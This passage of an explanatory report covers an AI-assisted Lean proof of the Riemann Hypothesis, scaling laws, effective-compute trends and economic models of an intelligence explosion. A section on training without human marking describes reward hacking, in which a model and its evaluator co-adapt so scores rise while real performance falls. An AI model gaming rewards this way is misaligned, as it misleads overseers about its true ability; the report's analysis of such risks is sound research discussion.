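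A rough comparison suggests something much shorter. Mehta describes how agents from the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into some 16 million lines of Lean. That is about 2,100 lines a page, and at that rate Alpöge's code would correspond to about 8,300 pages. This estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because the ratio of a formal proof's length to a human one's, which Computational Complexity (2026) calls the de Bruijn factor, varies between subjects, and nobody knows how much unnecessary code Claude wrote.

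By December no readable version had appeared, though researchers had begun work on shorter ones. The Clay Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could have the prize. Its president said the prize's rules came from "a pre-AI era". Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists the conditions for the prize, which include a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The delay is no reason to doubt the theorem.

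### A warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the proof is alarming. He wrote that for three decades people had named the Riemann Hypothesis as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but could be enriched further by the same process.

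His best point is that if AI solves several hundred of the thousands of open problems, those may just be the ones that suit it. That explanation is weaker for a problem people chose beforehand, like this one, which AI solved years before most forecasters expected.

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. The example shows how a harmless-sounding request could end terribly, and any hard problem would serve. A better reason to use the hypothesis as a test comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A machine that could supply either on demand would be very impressive. In The Algorithmic Bridge's view, Claude used a great deal of existing mathematics without inventing a new kind,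 but according to Understanding AI, the proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Chaining √X theta lifts together may turn out to be the kind of connection Tao meant.

### The jockey and the horse

Gary Marcus wrote on 22 November that expert human guidance had been essential and that AGI had not arrived. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, made a similar point more warmly. He compared Alpöge to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report (quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*).

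An earlier attempt supports them. In late July Jarred Sumner, also working for Anthropic, asked an unreleased Claude to settle the hypothesis. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* recounts that it tried more than 600 approaches without making progress. When Sumner urged it to take a leap of faith in its own abilities, it answered, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." In the autumn Alpöge, a number theorist who had thought about the problem since his student days, chose the direction, and the work succeeded in six weeks. The comparison isn't clean, because he could also draw on the results of October and may have had a better model.

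Claude needs much less help when someone has already found a proof. Anthropic describes how a team of Claude agents spent eleven days in August writing a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line goal. So Marcus is probably right about the Riemann proof, and Alpöge mainly supplied a sense of where to look. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of that a less expert person could have supplied, or whether the next model will need it.

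Marcus's other conclusion doesn't depend on whether Claude found the proof alone. Almost no human could have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, so a system wouldn't have to prove it to count as AGI. Even if Claude had found the proof entirely alone, it could still have been worse than an office worker at much of the job.

### A proof that explains nothing yet

Many mathematicians had other complaints about the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the aim of mathematics is to answer "why?", and that this proof doesn't do that at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof came from AI.

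Their objection is about what a proof is for, and it may fade as people work through the argument. Sumner's session produced a partial result about the zeros of the zeta function. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine has since confirmed it with a more intuitive argument and gone further than Claude did. If something similar happens with the full proof, mathematicians will get their explanation, but it will come later and they will have to work it out themselves.

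The complaint also bears on how these systems reason, because even within mathematics Claude seems to be superhuman at proofs, which a program can check, and poor at explanations, which no program can reliably grade. Claude helped to write 17 million lines that passed every check, but Alpöge thought any written version would be "slop". Alpöge also used Claude to write the six-sphere paper from August, on another problem in geometry. It ran to nearly 100 pages, and the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that it was "so poorly written" that readers would struggle with it.

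There are other possible reasons for this. Perhaps no short explanation of the proof exists, or Anthropic has put little effort into teaching Claude to write mathematics well. Alpöge also published within days of finishing. But you would expect this pattern if skill at checkable tasks carries over poorly to other tasks.

### Why a checker makes such a difference

During training, Lean can check a model's proofs automatically, without human judges. It can also check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, whereas an ordinary answer key has to come from someone who already knows the answers. Training with Lean therefore isn't limited to what people already know.

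Checking also helps while the model works. If Claude wrote just one faulty line in every million, its chance of writing 17.4 million lines without a fault would be about one in 36 million. But because Lean rejects each faulty step, Claude can try again until the step passes. Even a fairly careless model can therefore complete an enormous proof if it has enough time and good enough ideas.

Gautam Mukunda of the Yale School of Management draws a general argument from this in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times. Coding, mathematics and weather forecasting have plenty of data, fast feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. But curing cancer depends on experiments with living systems that take years to respond. He writes that intelligence might raise the share of experiments that succeed, but it can't avoid the wait.

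Suppose one drug in ten works and each trial takes five years. A machine that doubled the success rate would cut the expected number of trials needed to find one that works from ten to five. That would be very valuable, especially if hospitals ran the trials at the same time. But a model that learned only from its own trials would have very few results to learn from in a decade.

Slow feedback is less of an obstacle when people have already collected it. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. Skills learned on checkable work may also transfer to work that is harder to check. Claude could not have used a program to confirm that √X was the right length for the chain, because Lean verifies finished steps, not whether an idea is promising. Yet the model, trained largely on right and wrong answers, had somehow acquired some judgement about where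 to look for an answer. Carina Hong, the chief executive of Axiom Math, likewise says that her company's agents have developed taste on their own, though she has a commercial interest in the claim.

In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Even in mathematics, feedback on what is worth proving is still slow, because it may take a generation to see the value of a good question.

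### Training without an answer key

The August survey Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, asks how models could keep improving once people can no longer mark their work. It sorts training methods into a ladder according to what people still have to provide:

- At L0, people judge each attempt.
- At L1, their judgements go into a reusable evaluator, such as a second model that scores answers.
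- At L2, the rewards no longer depend on human evaluation.
- At L3, the system also generates its own tasks and practice environments.
- At L4, the model, its rewards and its tasks all develop together, with little continuing human input. The survey treats this level as an ideal.

Developers can have another model grade an essay or a business plan against written criteria. They can also reward answers that the model being trained is confident in, or that most of its attempts agree on. These scores only approximate what people want, so training also reinforces answers that score well without being good. If ten of sixteen attempts share a mistake, rewarding agreement with the majority makes that mistake more common. If the grading model favors long, assured answers, the trained model will learn to write them.

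Yang and colleagues call exploiting such weaknesses reward hacking. They also warn of "feedback drift" and a curriculum that collapses into tasks that no longer teach the model anything. In the worst case, the model and its evaluator adapt to each other, so scores keep rising while performance by any independent standard stalls or falls. They recommend evaluating the feedback and the practice tasks separately from the model's abilities.

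The survey gives reasonable grounds to think that developers will extend this kind of training well past mathematics and code, because they can reward any action that has an observable result, such as a completed booking or a working machine. But it doesn't show that rewards based on confidence or another model's opinion can produce anything like the advances of 2026. In mathematics, developers had Lean, and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past it.

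Yudkowsky and Mukunda agree more on this than their tones suggest. Yudkowsky limits his prediction to things one can definitely test, and Mukunda agrees that AI is strong where feedback is fast and clear. They disagree about how much that covers. A superintelligence as Bostrom or DeepMind define it would also have to excel in fields that are harder to test, including politics, strategy and most of the humanities. The proofs are little evidence of whether today's methods will produce such a system, though Claude's trouble with exposition is a bad sign.

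### Judging work that nobody can mark

A related problem would remain even if the training worked. People would need some way to tell that it had.

Mathematicians faced a similar situation in 1998, when Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years reviewing it and ended up "99% sure". Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which took until 2014, whereas the Lean community certified Alpöge's far longer proof in a day.

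Outside formal proof, judges face the same difficulty as the referees, or a worse one. Yang and colleagues observe that once tasks reach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. This has already happened with a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome, had been working on his own proof without AI, and a colleague made the 940-page draft public hours after Alpöge's announcement. TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that several people soon used AI to find possible problems in it. This kind of help is fairly safe to use because a specialist can confirm a gap once somebody points to it. Relying on a model's failure to find problems is riskier, particularly if the model shares its training, and so its blind spots, with the model that did the work.

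Laypeople can't judge even the easy cases. On the day Alpöge published, a physics student announced that she had found a potentially fatal flaw, and accounts with large followings passed the claim on. Singal (2026) reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that, according to experts, the proof has held up. Anyone with a large enough computer could reproduce the answer to that dispute. But if a company claimed that its system had found a better way to run a central bank, economists would probably argue about it for years, with some of them consulting the same system.

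## The argument that scaling will close the gap

The proofs don't settle whether today's methods will work in fields where no program can check the answers. Many people in the industry expect that they will, given enough computing power. They argue that developers can keep multiplying their models' computing power for years, that models improve predictably as computing power grows, and that the improvement will eventually amount to general reasoning. Good measurements support the first two claims, but the third is mostly extrapolation.

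### The scaling formula

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted a formula to their losses:

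loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fit supplies the other five numbers.

- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a stranger's sentence will end.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training data.

The computing power needed for a training run is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data, so a developer with a fixed computing budget who doubles the size has to halve the data. One study recommended that a developer with ten times the budget make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters,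 on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's older Gopher had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Chinchilla used about as much computing power as Gopher and did better on a wide range of tests.

The rule was right, but the published numbers were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph, and found that the formula didn't fit them. The program that searched for the best values had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed, and rounding had made the fit worse. The corrected formula is

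loss = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The corrected version implies an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, while the faulty version implied about 70. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts behind the original analysis and found that its main results held up under fairly large errors.

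The correction does make scaling look less promising in one respect. It reduces the loss that more scale could remove from a model like Chinchilla from the published estimate of about 0.23 to about 0.16. The table applies the corrected formula to larger models. Its last column converts each loss into a number of equally likely choices for the next token.

| Computing power | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Choices |
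|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 7.2 |
| 100 times as much | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 6.6 |
| 10,000 times as much | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.85 | 6.3 |
| Unlimited | | | 1.82 | 6.2 |

The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 and the next one by only 0.04. The larger models are also far outside the range of the experiments, which stopped at about 16 billion parameters.

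### Prediction error and reasoning

The formula covers only text prediction, not reasoning or any other task. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a problem that takes long reasoning, and the probability a model gives the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. That would be an enormous gain in ability, but it would lower the average loss by only about 0.005. The model could get the same reduction by learning more surnames and spelling habits. Loss can therefore fall smoothly whether reasoning improves gradually, suddenly or not at all.

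A respectable argument for scaling is that better prediction requires better reasoning. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the factors. To predict that page from left to right, a model would have to factor the product, which is much harder. So a model that predicts text isn't limited to the abilities of the people who wrote it. But pages like this are rare, and a model can reach a very low loss without mastering them.

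Genewein and colleagues report that scaling laws have predicted the performance of larger models in the same family remarkably well, but have failed in other settings. They add that some abilities may have seemed to appear suddenly only because of how researchers scored the tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, lists the regularity of scaling laws among the useful inputs to AGI forecasts. This is fair if forecasters keep in mind that loss is the quantity that scales most regularly.

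### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

Until about 2023, companies mainly scaled pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing reinforcement learning as "a new focus of scaling" from 2024. Developers could then spend more on having models practice checkable tasks, and they or their customers could spend more on each answer by letting the model reason for longer. The two are linked, because much of what reinforcement learning teaches a model is how to make good use of a long chain of steps.

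At first, developers could scale up reinforcement learning with little extra computing power. If it takes up 1% of the computing power in a training run, a developer can multiply it by 100 and only about double the total. This helps explain why reasoning models improved so quickly after the first ones appeared in September 2024. But this advantage seems to be ending. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more, so another hundredfold increase would now multiply the total by about 50.

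### The growth of effective compute

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach some level of performance, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate its yearly growth from three trends over the past decade. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same performance to about a third. They multiply these gains to get 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to 10.

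Over five years the result depends greatly on which of the trends continue:

| Trends that continue | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25 times | about 180,000 times |
| All three, but spending levels off after two years | 11.25, then 4.5 times | about 11,500 times |
| Hardware and algorithms only | 4.5 times | about 1,850 times |
| Hardware and spending only | 3.75 times | about 740 times |
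| Hardware only | 1.5 times | about 8 times |

The growth in spending is the least likely to last. If spending grew 2.5 times a year, it would be 98 times larger after five years. Meta expected to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026. With that growth, it would spend more than $13 trillion in 2031, which no company could raise.

Genewein and colleagues cautiously estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a given job would fall by a factor of four each year. A job that needs $1 billion of computing power today would need about $250,000 worth in six years. Even if the best models stopped improving, things that only a few companies can now afford would become widely available.

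The figure for algorithms is the least certain. Another cited estimate is a 6-fold improvement a year instead of 3-fold, which would make the five-year total 32 times larger. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, so a halt in spending might also slow progress on algorithms, and 1,850 times could be too high.

A hundredfold difference in effective compute may matter less than it sounds. If we treat effective compute as ordinary computing power in the corrected loss formula, the full trend removes about 88% of the loss that scaling can remove, compared with about 74% without growth in spending. If loss is a good guide to ability, progress would slow but continue if spending stopped growing.

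### Whether capability has followed

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, the method estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models tested on several of them, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so a score is informative only in comparison with another model's.

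Since September 2024, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year, with the record rising from 136.6 (OpenAI's o1-mini) to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) in June 2026. Models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, instead divided the record at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before then and 15 afterwards. The first reasoning models came out five months after that date, so they may not be the whole explanation for the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also examined three other measures and found the acceleration in only some of them.

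The clearest evidence for the newer kind of training comes from two models that DeepSeek released less than a month apart. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on the same base model with reinforcement learning, scored 139.7. The difference is about a year's progress at the old rate, and the margins of error don't overlap. GPT-4.5, a very large model without the new training, scored 137.6, well below the 142.7 that o1 had reached two months earlier.

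Critics of the scaling argument can say that progress sped up because of a new method, not because pretraining grew. Supporters can reply that the new method arrived in time, worked on top of the old one, and also benefited from more computing power.

The index has risen in a straight line while effective compute has multiplied. At Genewein and colleagues' rate, each tenfold increase in effective compute has come with a gain of roughly 14 points. If that relationship held and spending stopped growing, the index's growth would slow to about 9 points a year. But nobody knows how many points general reasoning would take, and the index doesn't define a score for superintelligence. Benchmarks also need answers that someone can grade, so a high score is weak evidence about the fields where the proofs of 2026 left the most doubt.

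### What could stop it

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, most of which could also delay AGI. They pair each with developments that might offset it.

| Obstacle | What might offset it |
|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Data from models and simulations; methods that need less data |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI; greater efficiency; large building projects |
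| Pretrained neural networks aren't enough | Extensions of today's methods, or replacements for them |
| Research gets harder | AI that helps with research |
| Models can't form new concepts | Many copies working together; learning by interaction |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman general ability | AI that helps people to write tests and give feedback |
| Governments or companies slow down on purpose | Economic, political and military competition |

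Genewein and colleagues treat the size of every obstacle as an open question. Several of the remedies also depend on AI getting better, which the obstacles would prevent. They answer that systems below the level of AGI may already be good enough to help, but how much these systems can help is uncertain.

### Limited data

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. If training data stopped growing at 14 trillion tokens, the loss would stay above 1.85 under the corrected loss formula, however large the model became. Better text would help, and Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study that found developers need fewer tokens per parameter when the data is better.

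The obvious remedy is to train models on text written by models, but doing this naively makes them stop improving or even get worse. A model that imitates its own output gets no new information and is trained to repeat its mistakes.

A better version of the argument is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then looks further ahead and usually finds a better one. DeepMind trained the network to suggest the move the search had found, which made the next search stronger, and repeated this until the program was superhuman. Developers do much the same when they train a language model on the best model-written solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1.

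This works only if there is a way to tell good solutions from bad ones. In chess the rules settle who won, and in mathematics Lean can check the proof. In some other fields, simulations can supply unlimited practice if someone can build an accurate one. The shortage of data is therefore a weak objection to further progress in mathematics and programming, but a much stronger one where progress still depends on human examples. Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage to slow progress rather than stop it, if developers can expand simulation and generated data about as quickly as computing power.

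### Rising costs and poor returns

Money, chips and electricity may also run short. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes a study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, of whether current trends could continue to 2030. Epoch AI judged that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it found. That conclusion is plausible for a few years, but the arithmetic on Meta's spending shows why it can't hold for long. Adding chips also helps less when they spend more of their time waiting for data from one another.

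The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord makes a more specific objection in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models, he estimates that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much test-time compute. That increase would make a whole training run about 100 times larger if reinforcement learning started at 1% of the run, and about 5,000 times larger if it started at half. Ord concludes that such increases will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from reinforcement learning will have to come from longer reasoning.

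One likely reason for the poor returns is that a model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single reward of 1 or 0.

Relying on longer reasoning shifts spending from training, which happens once, to each answer. A company that spends $1 billion on training and then answers 10 billion questions has spent 10 cents per answer on training, and each further question lowers that average. But if an answer takes 10 cents of test-time compute and the model needs 100 times as much to do better, every better answer costs $10.

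Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of this but expects the burden to shrink. The price of any given level of ability falls quickly, the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and developers have probably become much more efficient at it since training the models Ord studied. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to do things it could not have done before with any amount of test-time compute. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. If it fell by a factor of 10 each year, the $10 answer would cost 10 cents after two years.

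Ord's 10,000-fold increase may also be within reach. Effective compute would grow that much in just under four years if all three trends continued, or in about six if spending stopped growing. This assumes that reinforcement learning algorithms improve as fast as algorithms in general have, which nobody has shown.

Ord gives a good reason to expect progress to become slower or more expensive, but not to stop. High running costs would limit how many people could use a superintelligence, though a government might still pay millions of dollars for an answer that ten thousand experts couldn't find. A more serious problem for the scaling argument is that, according to Genewein and colleagues, today's models soon plateau when given more test-time compute. Spending more money can't fix that unless training also improves.

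### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner objects that models may never outgrow the concepts people have given them, even with unlimited data and money. On this view, models have done so well on recent tests because they have mastered what people already know how to describe and check, but their progress might not continue beyond that, and more text of the same kind wouldn't help.

AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, because it became superhuman without studying any human games. But DeepMind gave it the rules, which completely described its world. A scientist has to work out what the relevant objects are before looking for laws about them.

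Genewein and colleagues suggest that models might get past the barrier by learning from raw sensor data and their own experiments. Progress would then be slower, because many experiments run in real time.

The barrier seems most relevant to great scientific discoveries, but a modest version of it also applies to ordinary reasoning. Before they can speak or read, infants learn that objects still exist when out of sight and that unsupported things fall. If a machine needs that kind of learning to reason reliably about the physical world, training on more text may be the wrong way to provide it.

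### Extensions and replacements

Genewein and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of rapid progress, but even they report broad agreement that the current approach won't reach AGI. However, they distinguish between extending that approach and replacing it.

An extension keeps the large pretrained network and adds something to it. One example is a design that needs less computation to handle long texts. A standard transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, compares every token with every other, so doubling a text's length roughly quadruples the computation for those comparisons. In some newer designs, the computation only doubles. Better memory and continual learning might also be extensions. Genewein and colleagues think that AGI will need some of these extensions, and many researchers are already working on them.

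A replacement would be a completely new kind of network or training, perhaps running on hardware that works more like neurons. Genewein and colleagues expect researchers to turn to replacements mainly if the extensions stop working.

They also describe problems that come from training on previously collected data and so might force a replacement. Suppose a model learns from medical records in which doctors gave a drug only after seeing a test result that the records leave out. The model learns that the drug and the disease go together. When it later prescribes the drug, it may treat its own choice as a sign that the patient has the disease. More records of the same kind would make it more confident in this mistake. It could correct the mistake by learning from the results of its own decisions, which reinforcement learning already allows to some extent.

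The best-known people who say that something is missing disagree about how much has to change:

- Yann LeCun wants something close to a replacement. He favours world models, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen next. His version predicts an abstract description of the scene instead of every pixel, and a system would choose its actions by trying them out in the model first.
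- Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that AGI would probably take one or two more breakthroughs. His bar for AGI is higher than the median human, since he wants a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He also wanted developers to push scaling as far as it would go, because he expected it to be at least a key part of the final system.
- Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research. He said that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but has a less promising career than a talented one who practised for 100.
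- Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel a month earlier that AGI was about a decade away. He named continual learning among the missing abilities. He also complained that reinforcement learning rewards every step of a successful attempt, including the wrong turns.

Sutskever's view counts especially against the idea that superintelligence only requires more computers, because he runs Safe Superintelligence. He guessed that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. So he considers the goal reasonable even though the method is still missing.

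Sutskever and Karpathy spoke before the mathematical results of 2026. Those results make poor generalisation look like less of an obstacle in mathematics, but the complaint about continual learning still applies because current models lack that ability.

It isn't always clear whether a proposal would replace current systems or extend them. Genewein and colleagues give explicit world models as an example of a possible replacement, but they also discuss building world models into current systems. The distinction affects timing because companies can add an extension to a model they already have. Reasoning models began as extensions and were in wide use within months.

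Even if LeCun is right, much of the investment in scaling would still be useful. A new method might make many algorithmic improvements obsolete, since researchers developed them for today's networks. But existing data centres could run the new method unless it needed special hardware, so its inventors could test it with far more computing power than the inventors of the transformer had in 2017.

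## Whether AI that does AI research could close the gap

If current methods lack something that general reasoning needs, a narrow system that is good at AI research might help find it. A company pursuing superintelligence then wouldn't have to wait for people to work out general reasoning on their own.

Whether this could happen within a few years depends largely on how much each improvement speeds up the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, complain that people use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently, sometimes for any technology that contributes to its own improvement and sometimes only for one that improves itself with no human help. They ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without more people or computing power.

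### The growth model

They start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. A stands for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The model is

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β

where R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the effort makes A grow 1.74 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 1.32.

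Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and progress speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

The table gives the number of months that each doubling of A would take if λ were 0.8 and the first doubling took a year. In the last column, research effort stops rising after the third doubling because the laboratory has run out of chips for experiments.

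| Doubling | β = 0.4 | β = 1.2 | β = 0.4, limited chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.1 | 15.8 | 9.1 |
| Third | 6.9 | 20.9 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 5.2 | 27.6 | 6.9 |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 36.4 | 9.1 |
| Sixth | 3.0 | 48.0 | 12 |

With β at 0.4 and enough chips, the intervals between doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months. The formula must fail before then, because no algorithm can be infinitely efficient, but a great deal could happen first. With β at 1.2, progress slows down even though machines do all the research. I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but on this model it also depends on how fast ideas run out.

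*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that runaway growth to infinity also requires the time for each turn of the loop to rapidly approach zero. In the fast case above, the tenth doubling would take one month, but *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) points out that training a system from scratch takes months. If each turn of the loop took three months and doubled A, efficiency would rise 16-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two and a half times as fast as the threefold yearly gains of the past decade, so growth would be much faster but steady.

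### Chips for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method works until they try it, and trying it takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power for final training runs and the rest for experiments. A laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments a month could choose them better if it had a million extra AI researchers, but it could still run only ten. In the last column of the table, ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stays the same, so the sixth doubling takes as long as the first.

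Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace computing power. In their baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not necessarily stop the acceleration. In their alternative model, which includes the growing computing power needed for experiments near the size of the best models, the two are strong complements, so extra researchers would add little without extra chips. They acknowledge having limited data on research computing and wages. Both later helped write Cunningham's paper, which describes these findings as inconclusive.

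Eth and Davidson suggest a way round the limit. Better algorithms have reduced the computing power needed for experiments as well as training runs. A laboratory that could learn the same thing with a tenth of the computing power could run a hundred experiments a month instead of ten. This works well if results from small models carry over to large ones. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in pretraining has been faster at the largest scale (2.5-fold a year) than at small scale (1.5-fold), so small experiments might miss some of the improvements that matter most. Progress may also have been faster at large scale because researchers expected to have more chips every year and looked for methods that work at that scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, they might find other methods.

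### The case for an explosion

Past data can be used to estimate roughly how λ compares with β. When A grows at a steady rate, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, because the extra effort only offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both A and research effort have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the threshold between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down.

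Eth and Davidson are more optimistic. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models the process in more detail, but it draws heavily on the same earlier estimates, so it is not independent support for their conclusion.

In other versions of the argument, AI also improves hardware and the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The simulation can't predict when AI will be able to do all software research, which is much of what people disagree about.

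Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives separate odds for three feedback loops. It puts the chance that better software alone could sustain the acceleration at about 50%, compared with about 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The software loop is still the most important over the next five years, because companies can change software faster than they can build factories.

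The best-known warning is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less, a much lower threshold than infinite growth. They note that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

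How much a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress depends on λ. If λ is 0.8, progress is at first about 250 times as fast. If λ is 0.3, because copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, it is only about 8 times as fast. A shortage of chips would reduce either figure. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that the authors signed in a personal capacity and acknowledged that limited hardware, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. Their summary says, with what seems about the right caution, that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome these frictions.

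### What the companies have measured

The most quoted measurement comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, meaning Claude did the work with only high-level supervision. GovAI puts the share five months earlier at 1%. That is very fast growth, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company can check how they would rate a project that succeeded only because a person quietly fixed it.

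The share of work that AI leads is also different from the speed of progress. Suppose research consisted of tasks done one after another, and the 26% that AI leads took no time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. Claude also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead, so the real gain may be larger. Still, Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace caused by AI.

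The writer Ramez Naam made the same point that month in his essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* He reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. His question is fair, because Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen at a steady rate since late 2024. But the rate would also stay steady if AI's help were just making up for harder problems, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Naam's evidence counts more against an explosion that has already begun than against one that might begin later.

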